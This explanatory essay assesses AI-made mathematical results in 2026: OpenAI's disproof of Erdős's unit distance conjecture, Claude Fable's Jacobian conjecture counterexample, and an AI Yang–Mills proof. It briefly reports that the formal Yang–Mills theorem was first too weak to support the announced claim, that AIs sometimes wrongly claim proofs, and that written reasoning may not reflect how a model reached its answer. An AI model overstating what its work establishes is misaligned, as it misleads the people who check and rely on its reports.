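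*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. The study belongs to CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, whose members wrote down their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents had to decide for themselves what would make a convincing result, which is closer to Einstein's position than improving a measured score, so their failure was perhaps less surprising. However, a paper can be rejected for anything from a lack of ideas to a poorly made argument.

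Agents' scores also depend heavily on the software around them. MINT Research gives an example from the ARC puzzles, which Zahavy thinks require an abductive leap. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and later deleted its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Its apparent failure to find the rule was therefore partly due to losing its earlier work. Anyone who repeats Epoch AI's experiment should vary how the software handles memory, and will also need to withhold a new invention, because the newest models' training data already covers the old one.

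## The Erdős conjecture disproved in May 2026

Researchers who try to hide a known discovery from a model risk leaving traces of it in the training text. Unsolved problems avoid this risk. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled square grid.

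OpenAI did not name the model but described it as an internal, general-purpose reasoning model. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or paired it with software for searching through proof strategies.

### Counting pairs at distance one

Twenty-five points in a row, each one unit from the next, have 24 pairs at distance 1. In a 5 × 5 grid they have 40. The same grid has 48 pairs that are a chess knight's move apart, two steps in one direction and one to the side. These pairs are all at distance √5, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts them at distance 1.

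In larger grids it pays to choose longer moves. A point well inside the grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 8 at √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. The numbers under the root signs are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and the count doubles with each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The drawback is that longer moves need a much bigger grid, or too many of them lead off the edge. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances* works out the best compromise, which gives about

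n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit distances, where c is a constant. As n grows, log log n also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does better, apart from the value of the constant. To refute him, one needs arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

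Mathematicians wrote many papers on the problem but made little progress, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). The best upper limit, roughly n^(4/3), dates from 1984. Erdős's conjecture also seemed likely because something similar holds for most other ways of measuring distance. Nine mathematicians explain and assess the model's result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Thomas Bloom, writes that Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof but always believed the conjecture, so people probably spent most of their effort trying to prove it.

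### The counterexample

The model's construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in systems larger than the ordinary integers. One such system is the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Plotted in the plane, they form the square grid. The number 5 is no longer prime there, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives

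(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

which has absolute value 1, since 3² + 4² = 5². Adding it to any point therefore moves that point by exactly one unit. Other primes that split in this way supply more such moves, which is why Erdős's grid does well.

Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the model fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which presents the proof, adds i to a field L of real numbers to get a field K. The degree f of L is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. A prime that splits completely in K yields f pairs of factors instead of one. So t such primes give tf pairs, and there are 2^(tf) ways to take one factor from each pair.

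Only some of these choices can be turned into moves. The factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to any single number. They fall into h classes, and dividing one choice by another gives a number of the right kind only when both are in the same class. At least 2^(tf)/h of the choices must share a class. The proof therefore needs fields in which h stays below H^f, where H is a constant smaller than 2^t. That leaves at least (2^t/H)^f moves, a number that grows exponentially with the degree.

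Number theorists already knew how to build such fields. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to prove that some towers of number fields, in which each field contains the one before, are infinite. The fields in these towers stay simple enough to keep h under control. Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, later with Ravi Ramakrishna, worked out how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of a tower.

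The last step is to get back to the plane. A number in K has f complex coordinates, so the numbers the proof uses form a grid in a space of f complex dimensions. The proof keeps the grid points whose coordinates all lie within discs of a fixed radius. A move shifts every coordinate by exactly one unit, so if the discs are large enough, many moves lead from one kept point to another. The proof then discards every coordinate except the first, which is a point in the plane. No two points land in the same place, and the moves still have length 1. OpenAI's paper shows that

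n ≤ e^(Bf) and unit distances ≥ ½ n e^(γf/2)

where B and γ are positive constants that don't depend on f. Together these give at least ½ n^(1 + γ/2B) unit distances. The exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large n gets, which contradicts Erdős.

According to AIhub's *An AI solution to an 80 year old problem has shocked mathematicians* (2026), even the best later version of the construction starts to beat the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points. A system like AlphaEvolve could hardly have found it by scoring sets of points small enough to fit in a computer.

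### From prompt to published proof

People chose the problem, which was in a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from running through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

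An AI also wrote the prompt. In it, the AI defined the problem, asked whether Erdős's bound holds, and set out what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish. The prompt required a full proof or disproof but gave no hint about which was right or which methods to use. According to the energy research group EPRINC (2026), the computation took about 32 hours and cost about $1,000. Even the abridged version of the model's reasoning has more than 75,000 words, according to Nan Boyi (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*. The final answer takes up only a few pages.

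Nothing outside the model scored its ideas as it worked. A second AI system graded the finished answer as very likely correct before OpenAI's mathematicians examined it. So the model had less feedback than AlphaEvolve gets, though more than Einstein had in 1907, because one can check a mathematical argument step by step without waiting for an experiment.

OpenAI's staff then used AI to help verify and rewrite the proof, and sent a draft to outside mathematicians. Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, was soon convinced. Nan notes that Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had publicly criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about those problems, which makes his acceptance of this claim more persuasive.

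The outside mathematicians also simplified the argument. The model had used many primes once each, and Will Sawin saw that using a single prime many times was enough. The example in the companion paper uses the prime 101 and gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014. By early June several others had worked on improving it, as the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) show. Because interest in the problem had revived, Senger released an old, unfinished attempt to lower the 1984 limit, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026).

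A later experiment suggests that the discovery was not unique to OpenAI's model. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system of many agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same problem without internet access. It carried partial results and failed attempts forward from each round to the next, and after 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central plan. However, the researchers already knew that an AI had solved the problem when they chose it, and they gave their system an elaborate structure that OpenAI's model had worked without.

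### How much of the idea was new

Sendhil Mullainathan, senior author on the orbit experiment, considers the disproof a conceptual advance, according to Zhang. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding the disproof by brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, without the kind of sudden leap that Einstein made.

Zhang doesn't say which abstractions Mullainathan had in mind. The model's original answer contains no new named concept. OpenAI's paper defines a new term, "admissible datum", for a field and a set of primes that meet the proof's requirements, but that definition appears in the version that people edited. Alon and colleagues say the novelty lies in how the argument produces many moves and turns them into points in a plane, and above all in letting the degree of the field grow.

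Most of the rest has precedents. Hendrik Lenstra had used similar towers to construct error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes in much the same way for another purpose. But a high-dimensional grid is a much more natural thing to try for codes and sphere packings, which involve many dimensions from the start, than for a problem about dots on a sheet of paper.

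Sawin explains why a specialist could have come close to the disproof and given up. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose a different number field and take more and more points from it. Every field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would help. The bound improves only when the degree of the field grows while the points stay within a fixed size. This part of the story most resembles Zahavy's account of 1907, because the first steps in the right direction brought no measurable improvement. The model still found the disproof, which counts against the idea that a language model needs measurable improvement at every stage.

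Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time. So at least one person had thought of the main idea, and the model added the persistence to make it work. Bloom gives a similar explanation. Someone had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about towers to see that the right ones exist. Few people would have met all these conditions.

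Melanie Matchett Wood, also a co-author, goes further and believes that a group with the same expertise that looked for a counterexample a month earlier would have found one in about the time its members spent studying the model's. People who have already seen the answer can't easily judge this, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look obvious. Wood also concedes that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

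Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit for originality. He read its reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast range of ideas, then worked methodically after a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that". Shankar calls the proof very human but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, made a more modest claim, telling Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

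These judgements are compatible because Shankar is praising how the model combined the ingredients, while Bubeck is talking about the ingredients themselves, which people had supplied over decades. Wood objects that the paper doesn't properly cite closely related work, and Victor Wang thinks, based on the model's reasoning, that it probably drew on the papers of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A full account of people's contributions has to include those papers, even though nobody helped the model while it was working.

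### Whether a new combination is a jump

Zahavy does not count finding a known tool for a new problem as a jump. Grossmann did this when he found the Riemann tensor for Einstein, and Zahavy thinks a machine could do it too. The model did something similar when it found that Golod–Shafarevich towers would supply the required fields.

But the model first had to work out that it needed such fields. In a passage quoted in the companion paper, it suggested that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be a source of counterexamples instead of just a nuisance. It added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This was a guess about where an answer might lie, made before there was any proof. It does the job that Zahavy assigns to abduction, because it gave the model a starting point to reason from, although it doesn't explain an observation as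 a physical hypothesis would. The broad claim in his abstract, that generative AI has no mechanism for producing new hypotheses of this kind, looks wrong.

The disproof doesn't weaken the narrower claim that The Decoder reports, which covers only causes that nobody yet has words for, because number fields, degrees and towers all had names already. But one shouldn't apply that standard too strictly, since it would also rule out Einstein's light quanta and his falling observer.

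It makes more sense to judge a combination by what it changes. The equivalence principle required physicists to accept something new about the world, whereas the disproof changed mathematicians' minds about one conjecture. The disproof could still count as a jump in the wider sense that mathematics needs, which is an unexpected way of seeing a problem. Bloom says it shows that number theory is more useful for such questions than people suspected. He also says it provides no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Sawin ran into serious obstacles when he tried to extend the approach to two related problems. So a new combination of known ideas can be a jump, but this one was a small jump at most.

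Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, offers a way to put a number on that. He would measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. That is a single bit, but a valuable one, since Gowers had thought about the problem without ever considering that the conjecture might be false. Another would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third, which Sawin suggested, would be to let the degree of the fields grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related Erdős problem, on how few different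 distances n points can have, would need a much longer one because it used several surprising ideas.

Gowers admits that he is speculating, and nobody has worked out the numbers. But if jumps differ in length like this, a system that can make short ones may only need to search better to make longer ones. To defend the word "structurally", Zahavy would have to show that language models search far less efficiently than people do, and Gowers saw no obvious sign of that in the model's reasoning. However, one success doesn't show how efficient the search was. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many problems in the collection the model failed to solve, and Wood points out that the result doesn't show how often AIs have wrongly claimed to have a proof. Gowers expects AI to become good soon at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, none of which OpenAI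 had asked this model to do.

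## The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Alpöge, who works at Harvard and Anthropic, credited the discovery to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed the conjecture in 1939, and Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had so far played a significant role, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

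Zahavy's paper was attracting attention in the same weeks, and a commenter soon cited the result against it. But the result is harder to use as evidence than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture two months earlier, because Alpöge posted the answer and almost nothing about how Fable had reached it. For the Erdős disproof, OpenAI had released a long, though abridged, record of its model's reasoning.

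### Maps that one can undo

A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns the same number of outputs, each of which it works out by adding and multiplying. A simple example is

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or squashes space near a point. One calculates it from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Here the first output changes at rate 1 with x and at rate 2y with y, while the second changes at rate 0 with x and at rate 1 with y. The determinant is therefore

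1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

at every point. The map slides each horizontal line sideways without changing any areas, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), slides the lines back.

By contrast, the map (x, y) → (x², y) has Jacobian determinant 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0. It folds the plane along that line and sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so it can't be reversed.

If the determinant at a point isn't zero, the map is reversible in a small region around that point. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole, and its inverse must also be a polynomial map. If the inputs can be complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, therefore reduces the conjecture to the claim that local reversibility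 implies global reversibility.

Other kinds of function break this rule. The exponential function eᶻ, for example, is reversible near every complex number, but it equals 1 at both z = 0 and z = 2πi. Mathematicians hoped that polynomials were too rigid to behave like this. This is easy to prove for polynomials in one variable, because a polynomial with a constant rate of change is a straight line.

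### The map and how to check it

Fable's counterexample has three variables. Its outputs are

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

and they have degrees 7, 6 and 4. The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, where only the simplest terms matter and the map behaves like (z, y, 2x). Elsewhere one has to work out nine rates of change and combine them, and every term except −2 cancels. A computer algebra program does this almost instantly.

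It remains to find different points with the same image. Alpöge gave three, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all of which go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The calculation for the first point takes one line, and the one for the third is like the one for the second. If the determinant is correct, these calculations disprove the conjecture. The counterexample also extends to every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case is still open.

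Computers had checked all this by the next day, so there is no doubt that the map is a counterexample. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, a language for formal proofs, said that the result had already been checked in Lean by the time he woke up (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it separately in Isabelle, another such language.

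### What Alpöge disclosed

The counterexample in Alpöge's short post was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. He thanked his "close friend akhil for asking about it" and his "other close friend fable" for working during the final. Akhil is Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago. A person therefore chose the problem, which had been famous for decades.

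Alpöge did not publish the prompt, the conversation, the number of attempts or any code that Fable ran, and he did not answer Fortune's request for comment. His remark about the final suggests that the successful run took a few hours, but he was joking in a social media post and did not mention earlier attempts there.

This makes Alpöge's own part hard to judge. He has spent ten years using algorithms on problems of this kind, as Roytburg notes. In IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Ambhi Ganesan, who works on AI at the company, attributes the disproof to somebody who could steer the model really well. That is plausible, but Ganesan offers no evidence from the run. Alpöge may have given Fable a promising construction to try, or only a one-sentence prompt.

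Fable may also have built on earlier mathematics. In 1999 the Russian mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin published a two-variable map that has a constant determinant and isn't reversible. Its formulas involve division, so it isn't a polynomial map and didn't disprove the conjecture. A forum commenter, j2kun, quotes a conversation in which Claude calls this example "almost certainly" the seed of the new one. But a model that reads the finished answer can't see what another copy did during the original run. A reply in the same thread points out that nobody can know whether Fable used Vitushkin's example or whether the prompt included it.

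A second possible source is a draft on related maps that Adrian Vasiu had written with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, one version of which is dated January 2025. AI-written papers about the counterexample later appeared, and Vasiu thought they used the draft's notation and ideas. He suggested that the draft had entered the models' training data. Alpöge later said that the three should receive credit to the extent that their work came close to the result. Neither statement establishes that Fable relied on the draft.

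### Tao's explanation

Mathew complained to Fortune that AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Later the same day, Tao published a post on his blog, What's new, explaining why the map works. Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral researcher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, had posted a geometric explanation the day before and credited it to GPT. Tao wanted an explanation that needed little algebraic geometry and had as few unexplained coincidences as possible.

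Tao starts by multiplying a linear expression L = as + bt by a quadratic expression Q = cs² + dst + et² to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L, with the other two making up Q. Three different pairs of L and Q therefore give the same cubic, so the multiplication can't be reversed, and a counterexample needs a map with this property.

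There is also a trivial ambiguity, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it by requiring

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The left side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when L is a factor of Q. Requiring it to be 1 therefore also keeps L distinct from the factors of Q. Changing the product very slightly moves its factors only slightly, and it remains clear which of them was L, so the map is reversible near every permitted pair, though not as a whole.

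However, L and Q have five coefficients between them, and one condition leaves four dimensions. Tao gets down to three by also requiring the coefficient of s²t in the product to be 1:

ad + bc = 1

The pairs that satisfy both equations form a curved three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space. The conjecture is about maps from ordinary three-dimensional space, so there have to be polynomial formulas that convert points of this set to points of ordinary space and back, which isn't possible for most curved sets. If a isn't zero, one can choose a, b and c freely and solve for d and e. If a is zero, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, whose only solution is b = c = 1, and d and e are free. The two cases fit together smoothly, and Tao finds polynomial formulas for all five coefficients in terms of three new variables. When he writes the multiplication map in these variables,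 he gets Fable's counterexample apart from trivial changes.

Tao calls the unique solution at a = 0 a "key miracle". Only one of the three kinds of second condition he could choose from makes the set equivalent to ordinary space. He could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Tao used ChatGPT to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Readers of the conversation he shared, *Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*, described his questions as short and highly technical. He suggested one simplification after another, and at one point he asked ChatGPT to keep looking for a geometric reason for the miracle that didn't depend on coordinates. The commenter who cited the result against Zahavy offered this conversation as evidence of the leaps Fable had made. But Tao was trying to understand a finished map, and he calls his post a "digestion"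 of it. His explanation uses the idea of multiplying a linear and a quadratic expression, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Fable's reasoning did.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) makes this clearer by starting from a different picture. It builds on work by David Speyer, who published his account two days after Tao. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. For a suitable cubic curve, three tangents pass through a typical point of the plane. A position on the curve and a distance along the tangent there determine a point in the plane, and the map from these two numbers to that point reaches a typical point in three ways. Its determinant is twice the distance (in suitable units), so it is zero only on the curve itself, where two of the tangents merge. Gao then adds a third variable and changes the variables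 before and after this step so that the distance factor cancels. Solutions that would have merged on the curve now go to infinity, and the determinant never vanishes. Fable could have found the map by either route, or by a third that involved no geometry.

### Search or insight

Olivia Buzek, who works with software developers at IBM, said that a person could have solved the problem and that "the model tried more things". Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, said the result mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials. If they are right, Fable generated candidates, tested them and stopped when one passed. Alternatively, it may have worked out what a counterexample would have to look like and then written one down.

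The problem suits a search because a candidate is easy to check. Fable also did much better in the training experiments when each test was quick and needed few resources. But a program that looked only for constant determinants would collect endless useless examples, because every reversible polynomial map has one, including (x + y², y). The program would also have to test for reversibility. One quick way is to see whether any output factorises, because no output of a map with a polynomial inverse can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. Fable's third output is x(2 − 3xy − x²z), so its map has no polynomial inverse.

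Tao thinks brute force is highly unlikely to have found the map. For three polynomials of degree 7, the determinant has 1,329 coefficients that must be zero, but a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. His comparison is rough, since the map consists of three polynomials and two of them have lower degrees. With the actual degrees, there are 239 coefficients to choose and 679 conditions to satisfy, which is still far too many for a lucky guess.

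Using symmetry would make the search smaller. In Fable's map, multiplying x by a number t while dividing y by t and z by t² divides the first output by t², divides the second by t and multiplies the third by t. Someone who searched only maps with this symmetry and these degrees would have 20 coefficients to choose and 23 conditions to satisfy. A computer algebra program would have a realistic chance of solving a problem of that size. Mathematicians routinely look for symmetric examples first, so doing so here would not take exceptional insight. But somebody would still have to choose this symmetry from many others, along with the number of variables and the degrees, and a checker can't make those choices.

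Mathematicians had proved that if the conjecture holds for maps made only of linear and cubic terms, in any number of variables, it holds for all maps. That encouraged people to study maps with low degrees and many variables. One commenter recalled a postdoc who, about ten years ago, was searching through polynomials in some 16 variables. Fable's map was not an obvious choice given this literature. It has few variables and a fairly high degree, so converting it to that form would make it much larger. Still, several specialists already suspected that the conjecture was false in higher dimensions, so looking for a counterexample there did not take unusual courage.

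An amateur experiment gives some idea of which choices matter. SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, showed one copy of Fable the answer and asked it to write hints that didn't give the answer away. A second copy then tried to find a counterexample from the hints. If it failed, SonOfLilit had the first copy add help, and if it succeeded too easily, remove some. Four main hints came out of this:

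- Avoid the standard forms with many variables.
- Look in three dimensions, not two.
- Look for a map that reaches a typical point in three ways, not two.
- Combine two steps whose determinants are x and a constant divided by x, so that they cancel, and then deal with the gap at x = 0.

The third hint adds little, because a theorem from the 1970s already rules out maps that reach a typical point in exactly two ways. The fourth contains most of the idea. Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints sufficient to find it. This list is short by that measure, but the prompt that worked was much longer. SonOfLilit, who isn't a mathematician, thought the summary alone was probably too brief for Fable to succeed consistently. The experiment also can't show what happened in July, since its hints came from a copy that had seen the answer.

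The original transcript would help much more. Fable would have shown insight if it first described a three-to-one construction and then worked out the polynomials from it, much as OpenAI's model turned to number fields before it had a proof. A script that solved for unknown coefficients in one family of maps after another would count as search, although how Fable chose the families would still matter. The prompt is just as important, because if it mentioned three dimensions or Vitushkin's example, part of the credit would belong to Alpöge or Mathew. Even a full transcript might mislead, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

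SonOfLilit's runs suggest that Fable 5 doesn't simply know the counterexample, so researchers could test without Anthropic's help whether the model can find it. They could cut off its internet access, ask it about the conjecture a few hundred times without hints, and count how often it succeeds, then add one hint at a time. A success rate of one in ten without hints would make it likely that Fable found the idea itself. If it never succeeded until someone supplied the cancelling determinants, it would be reasonable to suspect that the July prompt had contained something similar. Running the test with and without a programming environment would show how much Fable's success depends on testing candidates automatically.

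Until somebody does this, the most likely account is a mixture, in which Fable or its users narrowed the problem to a promising family of maps and a calculation then produced the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) fits this account, since its title suggests that finding a counterexample needs no advanced machinery. Arno van den Essen wrote the standard book on the subject, but he wrote this note after a colleague had sent him the answer, which makes a simple route much easier to find.

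### Whether the counterexample was a jump

The counterexample needed no new axiom and introduced no new term, and tangent lines and the factors of a cubic are both very old subjects. The counterexample could still be a jump in the wider sense that mathematics requires, because it gave specialists an unexpected way to combine these subjects, but that depends on whether Fable had such a combination in mind. If Fable solved for 20 coefficients and got lucky, the counterexample belongs with AlphaEvolve's results, which Zahavy doesn't count as jumps.

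The order of events also differs from Einstein's. He had the equivalence principle in 1907 and the equations eight years later. Here the formula came first, and the ideas that explain it came over the following days from people who often used AI. Blumberg complained that a bare answer teaches mathematicians little, and compared it to a stone tablet announcing that cancer can be cured. His complaint was fair on the day, but the answer proved a good starting point for further work. On 20 July a mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples which includes, for every d from 3 upwards, a map that sends d different points to a typical point. Gao has since constructed maps in four and five dimensions and proved that they are not disguised versions of the three-dimensional ones.

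Buzzard thinks the harder skill is knowing what to ask. He told Roytburg that the questions machines come up with are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false", and noted that conjectures are named after the people who pose them. In this case, Keller and Mathew posed the question. Gao's paper gives more detail about the rest of the work than Alpöge's post. It states that the main idea and framework are Gao's own, that Fable helped with the proofs and the writing, and that OpenAI's Codex helped with checking and revision.

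## The proofs of autumn 2026, from Yang–Mills theory to the Riemann hypothesis

Most of the famous AI results of autumn 2026 were proofs that something holds in every case, or that an object with very demanding properties exists. Such proofs usually need a longer argument than a disproof, which can rest on one well-chosen example. In July, an AI proof of this kind had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are loops that together cover each edge twice.

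On 26 October OpenAI announced three results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which Wang Hong and Joshua Zahl had proved in three dimensions. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network. It makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the number of possible links. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

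People had posed all these problems, so if any of the proofs contains a jump, it must be in how the AI reached the answer. The proofs about Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis are the best places to look, because specialists had failed to solve either problem even though they knew exactly what they wanted to prove.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* ("Has OpenAI made up for Yang's old regret?", 2026) explains the idea with clocks. If everyone puts their clock forward by an hour, the time differences between cities stay the same. If each city resets its clock independently, a traveller needs to know the correction between one city and the next. In Yang–Mills theory, the laws of physics stay the same under independent resettings at every point of space and time, and a field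 supplies the corrections. Physicists later used such fields to describe the nuclear forces. Particles called gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together.

The theory seemed to require charged particles with no mass, which nobody had seen. Yang recalled in 2019 that he and Mills worried about this for a long time. They published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful and partly because quantum field theory still lacked an exact mathematical form, so the problem might disappear later. Wolfgang Pauli had done a similar calculation earlier and kept it to himself because of the same problem. Yang and Mills's decision to keep a principle that the evidence seemed to contradict looks much more like Einstein's decision of 1907 than like anything in the 2026 proof.

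Physicists have calculated with the theory for decades, and experiments agree with it. But they used approximations, and nobody had shown that there was an exact theory for them to approximate. In principle one predicts a quantity O by averaging it over every possible arrangement A of the field:

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) dA

S(A) is larger for stronger fields, so they get less weight, and Z is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The dA is the problem, because a field has values at infinitely many points and ordinary calculus doesn't define integrals over infinitely many variables.

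Physicists get round this by replacing space and time with a grid. A grid with ten points along each of its four dimensions has 10,000 points and 40,000 links between neighbours. For the strong force, each link needs eight numbers, so the average becomes an ordinary integral over 320,000 variables. Halving the spacing in the same region multiplies the number of variables by 16. To show that the theory is well defined, mathematicians have to prove that the averages converge as the spacing shrinks to zero and the region grows without limit, and that their limits define a quantum field theory.

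People had long agreed on what counts as a quantum field theory. Arthur Wightman drew up a list of axioms in the 1950s, and Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found a version in the 1970s that suits the averages above. The axioms require the theory to agree with special relativity, to have a single state of lowest energy (the vacuum), and to prevent events from influencing each other if light could not travel between them. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the Millennium Prize problem, requires axioms at least this strong and a theory that behaves at very short distances as physicists' calculations predict. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution.

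OpenAI's model constructed such a theory for the "pure" case, which has gluons but no quarks, and a computer checked the proof in Lean. OpenAI's announcement also covers the theory with quarks and "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of all known particles. According to DoNews, this material includes a grand unified theory, which treats several forces as aspects of one. That would be more relevant to Zahavy's argument than the pure case, because a unified theory rests on a new assumption about nature. But physicists proposed the first grand unified theories in the 1970s, so the model would need an original one. Even then, the proof would show only that the theory is consistent, and experiments would have to test whether it describes nature.

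### What the committee accepted

OpenAI described its manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" by organising the work of understanding them. Five physicists and mathematicians took on Yang–Mills theory. The chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had helped to write the Yang–Mills prize problem.

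The committee's main task was to compare the formal theorem with the announcement. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November they had finished with the pure theory. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

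A theorem could be too weak in this way because even a theory of particles that never interact satisfies Wightman's axioms, so proving that some theory satisfies them achieves very little. The theorem must also include conditions that only Yang–Mills theory would meet, and choosing these takes knowledge of the physics. People had to establish that the construction was better than the statement OpenAI had offered as its test.

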